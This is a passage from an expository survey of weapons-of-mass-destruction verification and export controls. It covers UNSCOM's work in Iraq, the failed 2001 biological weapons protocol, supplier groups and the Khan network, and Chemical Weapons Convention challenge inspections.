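The Soviet case counts against the claim that only small programmes can stay hidden. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and had whole towns of its own, yet nobody abroad proved it existed until insiders talked.

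### How inspectors found Iraq's programme

The United Nations inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War worked out from the evidence that a secret biological programme existed. The Security Council had created a special commission, UNSCOM, to deal with Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the IAEA handled the nuclear one. Iraq told UNSCOM's first biological team in August 1991 that it had done only a little military research, and it repeated that claim for nearly four years.

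UNSCOM disproved Iraq's account by studying its imports. It asked foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq, and found that in 1988 Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosing hospital patients. By UNSCOM's count, Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted them nearly two centuries, but the medium spoils within about five years. It also came in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small packages because the medium spoils soon after a container is opened.

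Inspectors could find only about 22 of the 39 tonnes of growth medium. Iraq said the other 17 were lost when hospitals were looted in riots, and supported this with documents that UNSCOM considered fabricated. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used the missing medium to produce biological weapons.

On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam, a desert plant it had presented as an animal feed factory. It still denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over many documents and admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads. The inspectors had therefore established before the defection that there was a programme, but learned of the filled weapons only afterwards. UNSCOM supervised the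 demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

In effect, UNSCOM had drawn up a material balance for the growth medium instead of the germs. This worked because Iraq bought the medium in bulk from foreign companies that kept records. A country that makes its own medium, or whose drug industry uses thousands of tonnes of it, would not show such a gap.

The method can also mislead. A large discrepancy correctly exposed Iraq's programme in 1995, but eight years later the same kind of discrepancy pointed to weapons that no longer existed. Iraq had never proved what became of all its growth medium and anthrax. In making the case for war in February 2003, the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, cited UNSCOM's estimate that Iraq could have made 25,000 litres of anthrax. After the invasion, American investigators found no biological weapons stockpile and concluded that Iraq had most probably destroyed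 its agent in 1991 and 1992 without adequate records.

No treaty body has the powers that the Security Council gave UNSCOM over Iraq after the country's defeat. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, fly their own helicopters, use pictures from an American U-2 spy plane, take samples, seize documents and install cameras. Legal restrictions on Iraq's oil sales were to stay in place until the inspectors were satisfied, and Iraq faced air strikes when it obstructed them. Even with these powers and this pressure on Iraq, the inspectors needed four years.

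### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the convention had meanwhile begun to discuss an inspectorate of their own. In 1991, with the Cold War over, they appointed a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine only the scientific and technical side of verification. By September 1993 the group had evaluated 21 possible measures. Some, such as reading scientific publications, monitoring trade and studying satellite pictures, needed no access to a site. Others would send inspectors to a site to interview staff, audit records, take samples, or examine workers for signs of exposure or unusual vaccination.

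VEREX concluded that the measures could increase confidence "to varying degrees" and that some would strengthen the convention. It did not find that any single measure could determine whether a state was complying. The convention's members still found this promising enough to open negotiations on a legally binding protocol, which ran from 1995 to 2001.

The negotiators' draft grew to 23 articles with numerous annexes. As Feakes recounts, it still contained 1,100 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, when the chairman put forward a compromise text in April 2001. The compromise would have created an organisation modelled on the OPCW and given it three tools:

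- yearly declarations of the most relevant activities and facilities, such as biological defence work and vaccine production;
- visits to check declarations, some of them to randomly selected sites;
- investigations of suspected violations, either at a facility or in the area of an alleged attack.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would change that. He argued that the protocol would not make compliance verifiable and would do little to deter a determined government, because a violator could work at an undeclared site or clean up a declared one before visitors arrived. He also argued that visits would expose American biological defence work and the trade secrets of the world's largest biotechnology industry. Washington also feared that other states could use the text to challenge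 export controls.

Supporters replied that Mahley had set the wrong standard. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down, was among those who argued that the protocol only had to make cheating riskier and more expensive than it was under a treaty with no checks, not catch every violator. States could check their own intelligence against the declarations, and a government that left a large plant off its list would have to explain why. Supporters also pointed out that chemical companies had accepted OPCW inspections since 1997 without widespread theft of their secrets, and that the draft let the host limit what visitors saw. American negotiators had asked for some of the weaknesses Mahley complained of, in order to protect company secrets.

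Both sides had a point, and their arguments partly overlapped. Every concession that protected companies and defence laboratories made the protocol easier to accept, but it also weakened the case for the protocol by making the visits less able to expose a violation. The American objection about undeclared sites was sound, but it applies equally to ordinary nuclear safeguards, which the United States has always supported.

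Only the United States rejected the whole approach, but other states had objections too. Feakes notes that some members opposed using the compromise text and many wanted changes. Russia had spent years demanding agreed definitions and quantity thresholds, and several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls. The talks might have failed more slowly even without the American refusal. In December 2001, on the last day of the convention's five-yearly review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and members did not formally take up verification again for two decades.

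### The working group set up in 2022

The 2022 review conference agreed by consensus to create a working group on strengthening the convention, with compliance and verification as one of seven topics. The group also works by consensus, so any member can block its report.

The group was meant to finish in 2025 if possible. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, recounts how the group missed that target in December and how the annual meeting that followed lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Russian delegation called the discussion merely a "first reading" of the text, a description that the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, firmly rejected.

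The BWC Working Group is negotiating modest measures that would not create inspectors. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed another working group to examine on-site and off-site verification, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate alleged violations, and the possibility of a permanent organisation. The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Two other bodies would start earlier, one to review scientific developments and the other to help members with peaceful biology.

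At the session of 17–21 August 2026, delegates went through the text paragraph by paragraph. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the session began badly, with delegations declining to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. By the end they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, including almost all of the list of verification topics. That figure overstates the progress, because no paragraph counts until members accept the whole report.

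The hardest dispute was over trade. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological goods to them, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also described this issue as deeply contested. Delegates had not settled to what extent the new bodies' decisions should require consensus, or what role the annual meeting should have. The United States, whose president had called for an AI verification system the year before, questioned references to "legally binding" measures. Only Iran and Russia had objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions.

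Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to close on 11 December. On the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, and a path towards verification was still under discussion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

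### Whether the convention can be verified

Sceptics can point to false alarms as well as to the ease of hiding a small plant. Suppose that a country has 10,000 laboratories and factories that could grow dangerous germs, and one of them is making weapons. If an inspection catches a violator 95 per cent of the time and wrongly raises suspicion at 5 per cent of lawful sites, checking all of them would produce about 500 false alarms and probably one correct alarm. Nuclear inspectors can often settle a suspicion by measuring the material again, but biological inspectors frequently have to judge what someone intended to do with a lawful germ culture. A clean result may also falsely reassure other governments.

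Those who think verification is possible reply that inspectors would combine sources rather than visit 10,000 sites at random. UNSCOM did this when it compared sales records with hospital consumption. Inspectors would then concentrate on places where several signs contradicted the state's reports. To turn a culture into a usable weapon, an army also has to produce the agent repeatedly, dry and store it, test it in the open air, fill munitions and vaccinate troops. Each step leaves paperwork and people who know about it, and sometimes victims, as in Sverdlovsk.

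CBW Events' *The WG6 halfway point and setting the scene for compliance and verification* (2025) says that nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of verification since VEREX in 1993. Genetic sequencing has since become cheap and fast enough to compare a trace from a drain with thousands of known strains. The report also notes that members do not agree on what verification means for this convention or which sites and stocks it would cover, and that doubling spending would not double confidence.

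Much of the disagreement disappears once the size of the programme is specified. Inspectors with regular access and the right to ask suppliers for sales records would have had a fair chance of exposing Stepnogorsk or Al Hakam, or at least of forcing their owners to work on a smaller scale and at greater expense. But the evidence for this is weaker than supporters suggest, because the actual discoveries depended on defectors, a military defeat or the fall of a government, and the voluntary visits to Russia did not include the military laboratories.

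But an attack may need only a few grams. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax powder to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biological defence institute, who killed himself before prosecutors could bring charges. Genetic analysis had helped lead investigators to a flask in Ivins's care, which was kept for vaccine research, as the convention allows. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the science alone could not prove where the powder came from.

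## Controlling supply through export groups

In 1988, Iraq ordered 39 tonnes of growth medium, ostensibly for hospitals, that supplied its anthrax programme. An export official who had asked why hospitals needed so much might have stopped the order. The supplier groups try to make exporting countries ask such questions before goods are shipped.

### How the groups coordinate refusals

Each member of a supplier group writes the shared list into its own law, so a company that wants to export a listed item must apply to its government for a licence. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group consider factors such as whether the item suits the stated use and whether the buyer has been involved in secret purchasing (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). If officials refuse a licence, they notify the other members. A member that later receives the same request consults the government that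 refused. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American nonprofit, calls this the "no undercut policy".

Notices of refusal make it harder for a buyer to succeed by trying one supplier after another. Suppose a buyer approaches ten suppliers, each of which would refuse nine times out of ten. If they decide separately, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the buyer succeeds about 65 per cent of the time. If every supplier respects the first refusal, the buyer succeeds only when the first supplier makes a mistake, which happens 10 per cent of the time. The 65 per cent figure assumes that suppliers' mistakes are independent. In practice they are not, since a good cover story may fool them all.

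The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets stricter conditions for reactors, fuel and other specifically nuclear goods. A buyer country without nuclear weapons must have all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing equipment must meet further conditions, such as having the Additional Protocol in force. But the NSG does not check whether its members apply these rules.

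### The events that led to the four groups

| Group | Event that led to it | Goods on its lists | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | India's nuclear test in 1974 | Nuclear material and equipment, related dual-use goods | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group, 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 43, including the EU | No | No |
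| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Missile and rocket programmes in several countries, including South Korea and India | Missiles, drones and their parts | 35 | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | The end of the Cold War | Conventional arms, other dual-use goods | 42 | Yes | No |

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* records that Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards were also "lousy". Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975. France had not yet joined the NPT.

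In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and it emerged that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through normal trade. Exporting countries had different controls, so a buyer could go to the most lenient country. Australia invited the exporting countries to coordinate their controls.

The missile regime grew out of worries about rockets that could deliver nuclear weapons. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, and in 1980 India put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket, which used much the same technology as a long-range missile. The regime's strictest controls apply to systems that can carry 500 kg, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 km.

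Wassenaar replaced COCOM, through which Western countries had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, COCOM's 17 members began negotiating its successor in 1993, when they wanted to ease Russia's access to advanced technology. Wassenaar's rules are looser than those of the other groups. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, as long as it reports the sale.

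### What Iraq bought in the 1980s

Iraq's weapons programmes relied heavily on imports. German companies supplied equipment for a chemical weapons complex near Samarra that Iraq described as a pesticide plant. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a dye ingredient also used to make mustard gas. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

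Governments sometimes approved the sales. In 1987 Iraqi buyers took over Matrix Churchill, a machine tool maker in Coventry, England. Britain licensed its exports to Iraq even though some officials and ministers knew the machines were probably going to weapons factories. Three of the company's managers later stood trial for deceiving the licensing authorities, but the case collapsed in 1992 after a former minister testified. The control itself had worked, since the company had to ask permission. But many Western governments preferred Iraq to Iran in the war between them, and were lenient about exports to Iraq.

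The nuclear buyers exploited gaps in the rules. The NSG's 1978 list covered only goods made specifically for nuclear use, so it left out machine tools, furnaces and other equipment with ordinary industrial uses. Iraq also tried to enrich uranium with giant magnets, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Export officials were not looking for such an old technique.

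After the discovery of Iraq's programme, the NSG adopted a second control list, covering dual-use goods, in 1992. Two years later its members agreed to approve an export only if they were satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. It was no longer enough for the importing country to be a party to the NPT, since Iraq had been a party too.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. Urenco is a European company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the names of the companies that made the parts mattered even more to Khan's later career than the technology. He used such contacts to equip Pakistan's enrichment plant, and from the 1980s he and his associates also sold to other countries.

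The network sold two Pakistani centrifuges, the P1 and the P2. The P1 has an aluminium rotor, and the P2 has a stronger steel rotor that spins faster. The table draws on *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) and *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute.

| Country | Period | What the network supplied or offered |
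|---|---|---|
| Iran | From 1987 | Centrifuge designs and samples, then about 500 P1 machines in the mid-1990s |
| Iraq | 1990 | An offer of help with centrifuges and a bomb design, which Iraq suspected was a sting |
| North Korea | 1990s to early 2000s | About two dozen centrifuges, designs and lists of suppliers |
| Libya | 1997–2003 | An order for 10,000 P2 machines, uranium hexafluoride, a workshop and a warhead design |

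The network reportedly also offered help to Egypt and Syria, apparently without making a sale. Libya's order was by far the largest, for a plant that could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components, so the network had to find about a million parts.

A. Q. Khan's network spread the work among companies in several countries, many of which did not know what they were making. The best-documented of these companies is Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian firm whose factory had about 30 permanent staff. *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), a Malaysian police statement available from Iran Watch, describes the firm's role. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, presented the order as parts for the oil and gas industry. He sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to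 supervise production. Tinner took back each drawing when a part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore without difficulty, because the grades were not on a control list.

The police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company, but other people would also have struggled to identify the parts. Malaysia's nuclear experts could not confirm from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

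Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company, Tradefin, built equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges. Both countries belonged to the NSG, so other members sold to companies there with almost no checks on the final use. The workshops sent their products to Dubai with papers that named a false end user. The network repackaged the goods there, in a free trade zone with few controls, and shipped them to Libya.

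Spies exposed the network. American intelligence had penetrated part of it by 2000, and in October 2003 it learned that SCOPE's parts were on the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Tripoli. The ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy on 4 October, and the authorities removed five containers. The Malaysian police's inventory adds up to about 25,000 parts, or 2.5 per cent of what Libya needed. Parts from Turkey on the same ship reached Libya because nobody knew to look for them.

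RUSI points out that the seizure gave the United States and Britain proof they could show without revealing their informants. It strengthened their position in talks with Libya, which renounced its weapons programme in December. Early in 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Pakistan's president that the United States was about to publish what it knew. Pakistan arrested Khan, who confessed and received a conditional pardon. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him in person.

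The network had operated for about two decades. Albright and Hinderstein blame weak export controls, Pakistani governments that denied everything, and American governments that had evidence but put other priorities first. Better export control lists would not have solved the last two problems.

How much the network's customers gained is harder to judge. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have assembled its plant in four or five years. RUSI notes that much of the equipment was barely unpacked and that some was so poor that Khan had to replace it. Tradefin also tried and failed to make the P2's steel rotors, the most demanding component, even though the network had money, drawings and experienced engineers.

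### Catch-all controls

Much of what Iraq and Khan bought was not on any control list or fell just short of the listed specifications. A catch-all control lets a government block the export of an unlisted item if it has reason to believe that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme. Typically, the exporter must apply for a licence if officials warn it about the buyer or if it already knows the item is meant for such a programme. An exporter can sell an ordinary vacuum pump to a dairy without a licence, but needs one to sell the same pump to a front company for an enrichment plant.

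Several countries had catch-all controls before 2004, when the NSG decided that all its members should adopt them. In April of that year the Security Council passed resolution 1540, which requires effective export controls in every state, including those such as Malaysia that belong to no supplier group.

Catch-all controls are the best reply to the complaint that lists lag behind technology, because they can cover a product as soon as somebody invents it. However, they work only if someone is suspicious first. SCOPE's managers believed they were supplying an oil company, so a duty to report known weapons work would not have made them report anything. Officials could have intervened only if an intelligence service or another government had tipped them off.

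### Did controls slow anyone down?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many years export controls add to a weapons programme, because the same programme cannot be rerun without them. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp (2014) examined whether controls could stop states from building centrifuges. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and analysed what the machine requires. He concluded that technology had stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because their institutions could not manage a research programme.

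The study gives strong evidence that a determined, competent state can build a basic centrifuge, but less evidence about how much export controls delay that work. As a history of centrifuge programmes, it also leaves out governments that never started one because they expected trouble getting parts.

According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp does not want to abolish export controls, because he thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges. By Albright and Hinderstein's figures, a state would need about 2,000 Pakistani P1 centrifuges to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year, but only about 1,000 P2s. A state limited to the simpler P1 therefore has to build and hide a plant with twice as many centrifuges.

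Others put more weight on foreign help. Carnegie Endowment (2010), introducing a discussion with the researchers Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, stated that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely create programmes on their own. Albright and Hinderstein thought that without Khan, Iran probably could not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Even with his designs, Iran took from 1987 to 2006 to enrich uranium in a working cascade (a linked set of centrifuges), though it suspended the work for part of that time. This suggests that outside help saves some time but does not remove the main difficulties.

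In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that buyers can play competing suppliers off against each other unless the great powers restrain sales. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974 (about one every four years), two between 1975 and 1990 (about one every eight), and one between 1991 and 2014. The timing of this slowdown fits her theory, but export controls can't explain all of it. The NPT came into force in 1970, the Cold War ended, and several countries that could have built a bomb had American protection.

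In the 1970s France cancelled sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan under American pressure. This helped to end South Korea's attempt to build a bomb. Pakistan, however, turned to Khan's centrifuges, which were already under development, and built its first weapons with enriched uranium instead of plutonium.

### The exception for India

In 2008, the NSG exempted India, at the United States' request, from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear material under safeguards. This let India import reactors and fuel while keeping its nuclear weapons. In return, India agreed to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, separate its civilian and military facilities, let the IAEA verify the civilian ones, conclude an Additional Protocol and follow the NSG's export rules.

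Critics saw this as a reward for the country whose test had led to the group's creation. They also pointed out that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. Supporters replied that India had never joined the NPT and so had not broken it, and that the deal put more of its reactors under inspection. The added inspections strengthen safeguards, but they do not answer the charge of favouritism. Pakistan received no such exemption, and members have not agreed to admit either country.

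Russia and China had already interpreted the rules loosely to supply their own customers. The NSG lets exporters bypass its conditions to keep a reactor safe or to honour a contract from before 1992. Reitmann reports that Russia used both exceptions for sales to India between the late 1990s and 2007, and that China used the contract exception in 2004 to supply reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the old agreements contained no supply commitments, but they could not block the sales.

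Developing countries complain more broadly that rich suppliers use controls to hold back poorer countries' industries. The available figures give this limited support. In 2022 controls covered 2 per cent of the European Union's exports, and governments refused about one in fifty of those, or 0.04 per cent of all exports. These figures leave out sales that companies gave up on without applying. The NSG replies that nearly all its members' refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

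### The Wassenaar deadlock

Russia has blocked many additions to Wassenaar's lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The dispute affects quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and industrial 3D printing. Even before the deadlock, adding a technology could take up to three years. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the other members cannot expel Russia, because there is no procedure for it and any decision would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.

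Majority voting would have limited effect, because each government enforces the lists itself and Russia could still export items it had voted against controlling. The veto mainly prevents the other members from agreeing on a common list, so they have adopted similar lists separately. France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain and others introduced national controls during 2024. That September, the United States imposed controls on 24 technologies and exempted exports to countries with equivalent rules, which gives other governments a commercial reason to copy the American list.

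Switzerland announced matching controls in 2025 (The Quantum Insider, *Switzerland Expands Export Controls to Include Quantum Technologies*, 2025). The European Union then added the disputed technologies to its common list, and Britain introduced similar entries on 16 December 2025 (EMSNow, *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, 2025). The International Institute for Strategic Studies found that Western quantum controls were largely harmonised but legally separate by August 2026 (summarised in The Quantum Insider, *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, 2026).

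Wassenaar still has some use. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in June 2026 that members had discussed the new controls there before adopting them at home. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* says the four groups also made small updates to their lists in 2025. Russia's veto has therefore delayed and divided the new controls but has not prevented them.

The separate lists reach fewer countries. India and Turkey belong to Wassenaar, but neither appears in CSIS's timeline of countries that adopted the new controls in 2024. The lists also look more like an alliance's trade policy than a common rule against dangerous weapons, particularly to China, which applied to join Wassenaar but never got in. SIPRI warns that both the United States and China now use export controls as bargaining tools. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's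 travel to Wassenaar meetings.

Cooperation has weakened in the NSG too. Reitmann finds that its members share less information with governments they regard as rivals, which makes it easier for a buyer to try one supplier after another. Members also have not agreed to give the IAEA their notices of refused exports, partly because some worry about commercial secrets. Those notices could give inspectors an early sign of a secret programme, since a state often has to look for foreign suppliers before it has any activity to hide.

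## How far inspectors may look

Inspectors can use a record of suspicious purchases to decide which building to visit, but they still need permission to go inside. A building that could hide a banned weapon may also hold lawful secrets, so even an innocent state has reasons to keep inspectors out. The clearest example is the dispute over challenge inspections, in which one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a short-notice check of any site in another member state.

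### The American demand of 1984

On 18 April 1984 George Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a draft chemical weapons treaty in Geneva. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Bush told delegates that members would need to know that each state had destroyed its declared stocks and factories and had no others. Inspectors stationed on site could confirm the destruction. To rule out hidden stocks and factories, Bush proposed an "open invitation", under which each member would open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to international inspectors at short notice. Bush acknowledged that every country would lose some secrecy and said the United States would accept that.

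According to a U.S. Army article, the proposal became associated with the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal". The proposal was lopsided because the Soviet state owned all its factories, while most American chemical plants were private. Bush complained in the speech that some critics had called the draft a political manoeuvre before seeing it. They suspected that Washington expected Moscow to refuse.

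In 1986 American officials described the Soviet refusal of short-notice inspections as a key obstacle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*. But on 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted compulsory challenge inspections without a right of refusal, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States, which had proposed such inspections, then had to decide whether it could accept them itself.

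### Washington's retreat

American officials also proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They then concluded that such inspections would teach the Soviets too much about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

In the chemical talks, the American government still had no detailed position on challenge inspections about six years after Bush's speech. Britain had meanwhile run practice inspections at its own government sites. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, these were meant to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its secrets. Challenge inspections were still the main unsettled issue in May 1991, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms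 Ban Draws Closer*.

On 15 July 1991 Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States submitted a much weaker proposal, under which the inspected state would negotiate the site's boundary with the inspectors but have the final say. CBW Events calls this a radical departure from earlier ideas. Ten days later a British minister assured parliament that "intrusive challenge inspections" remained essential (Hansard 1991).

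Washington's retreat was a proposal with three co-sponsors, and it protected American military sites as much as anyone else's. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* therefore described it poorly when it criticised the retreat as a unilateral concession.

### The procedure and its time limits

The Convention's final text, completed in 1992, gives the inspected state no right to refuse but allows considerable delay. A member sends its request for an inspection to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council. The request must name the site, describe the suspected violation and supply the information behind the suspicion.

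The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote to stop it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the following limits for an undeclared site:

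| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The state learns which site the inspectors want to see | At least 12 hours before they arrive in the country |
| The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes a wider one | 24 hours after arrival |
| The inspectors reach the boundary | 36 hours after arrival |
| The inspectors get inside | 108 hours after arrival |
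| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more |

If the inspectors reject the state's wider boundary, the two sides can argue about it at the site for up to 72 hours. After that, the state's boundary applies. A state that uses every delay can keep inspectors out for 120 hours after learning the location, which is the same as the notice period for a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant. At a declared chemical plant, the maximum delay is about 39 hours.

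While they wait, the inspectors can photograph traffic, check departing vehicles and take air, soil and waste water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars that leave, so someone could easily carry out documents or a small sample, though it would be hard to remove tonnes of nerve agent.

### Managed access

Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, rules that let the inspected party shield secrets while showing that it complies. The state may lock away papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a cover. Kohen, Rivers and Gilbert report in *Managed Access* that most later arms control agreements adopted the idea.

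The state may also ask inspectors to choose a fixed number of buildings at random. If three of a site's 20 buildings contain weapons, inspectors who may enter five have about a 60 per cent chance of picking at least one that does. If only one building contains weapons, the chance is 25 per cent. Good intelligence about which buildings to choose would improve these odds considerably.

The inspected state may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. This protects a company's formulas, but before 2020 it would also have hidden a store of novichok, which was not yet on any schedule.

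British officials concluded from their practice inspections that inspectors could be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when their hosts were too helpful. The United States was more cautious. Its 1998 law implementing the Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention gives members no such right.

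### Why nobody has requested one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker (2002) noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent by requesting one.

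One possible explanation is that governments comply because they know anyone can demand to look. Deterrence may work on some states, but it did not stop Syria from hiding bombs for a decade. It also does not explain why governments that believed they had found a violation did not use their right to demand an inspection.

Fear of finding nothing explains more. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as conclusive as filled munitions. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site is making weapons, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it is. They would find no proof 60 per cent of the time. The suspicion would still have a two-thirds chance of being correct, but the accused government could claim that the inspection had cleared it.

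Accusers may also fear retaliation, since the accused state can demand to inspect one of their sensitive sites. This risk matters most to countries with many secret military programmes, which also have the best intelligence about other countries' violations.

Finally, a request can expose the intelligence behind it. The accuser should give the site's coordinates to the nearest second if possible (about 30 metres in latitude), and the accused may be able to work out from them which employee informed. A vaguer request would protect the informant but make inspectors more likely to search the wrong building. The fear of a fruitless inspection and the need to protect sources therefore reinforce each other, and probably explain most of the reluctance.

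Practical obstacles also limit inspections. In 2002 Tucker brought together 28 experts from eight countries to work through an imaginary inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. The scenario required 30 inspectors, but the available flights had only ten seats each, and paying for the trip meant cancelling routine inspections elsewhere.

As an alternative to a challenge inspection in Syria, members could from September 2013 name any site they suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons programme, and the OPCW was to inspect it unless the Director-General judged this unwarranted. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, nevertheless discussed requesting a formal challenge inspection after the Douma attack, and called it "uncharted territory". As with the IAEA's special inspections, long disuse has probably made a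 first request seem more hostile.

### The minimum and maximum of transparency

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a mathematical model to explain why states so often fail to agree on inspections. One state could arm secretly, and another wants to prevent this. A deal would spare both the cost of an arms race or a war, so the second state can offer the first part of the saving as a reward for not arming. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the deal deters cheating if:

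(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the second state can offer as a reward, G is what the new weapon would be worth compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, because the reward stops as soon as the weapon appears or monitors notice the attempt, and the right side is the cheat's expected profit.

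Suppose S is 60, G is 400, k is 10 and λ is 10 per cent. The expected profit is 30, and to deter cheating, monitors must notice at least 44 per cent of attempts. If λ rises to 15 per cent and nothing else changes, they must notice at least 80 per cent.

Access also has a maximum, because inspectors may learn things that would help their own government in a war. Above that maximum, their government would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, and the inspected state foresees this and refuses to allow it. If the maximum in the example lets inspectors notice 60 per cent of attempts, the two states can agree in the first case but not in the second. If inspections revealed only violations, there would be no maximum, and in the model a deal would always be possible.

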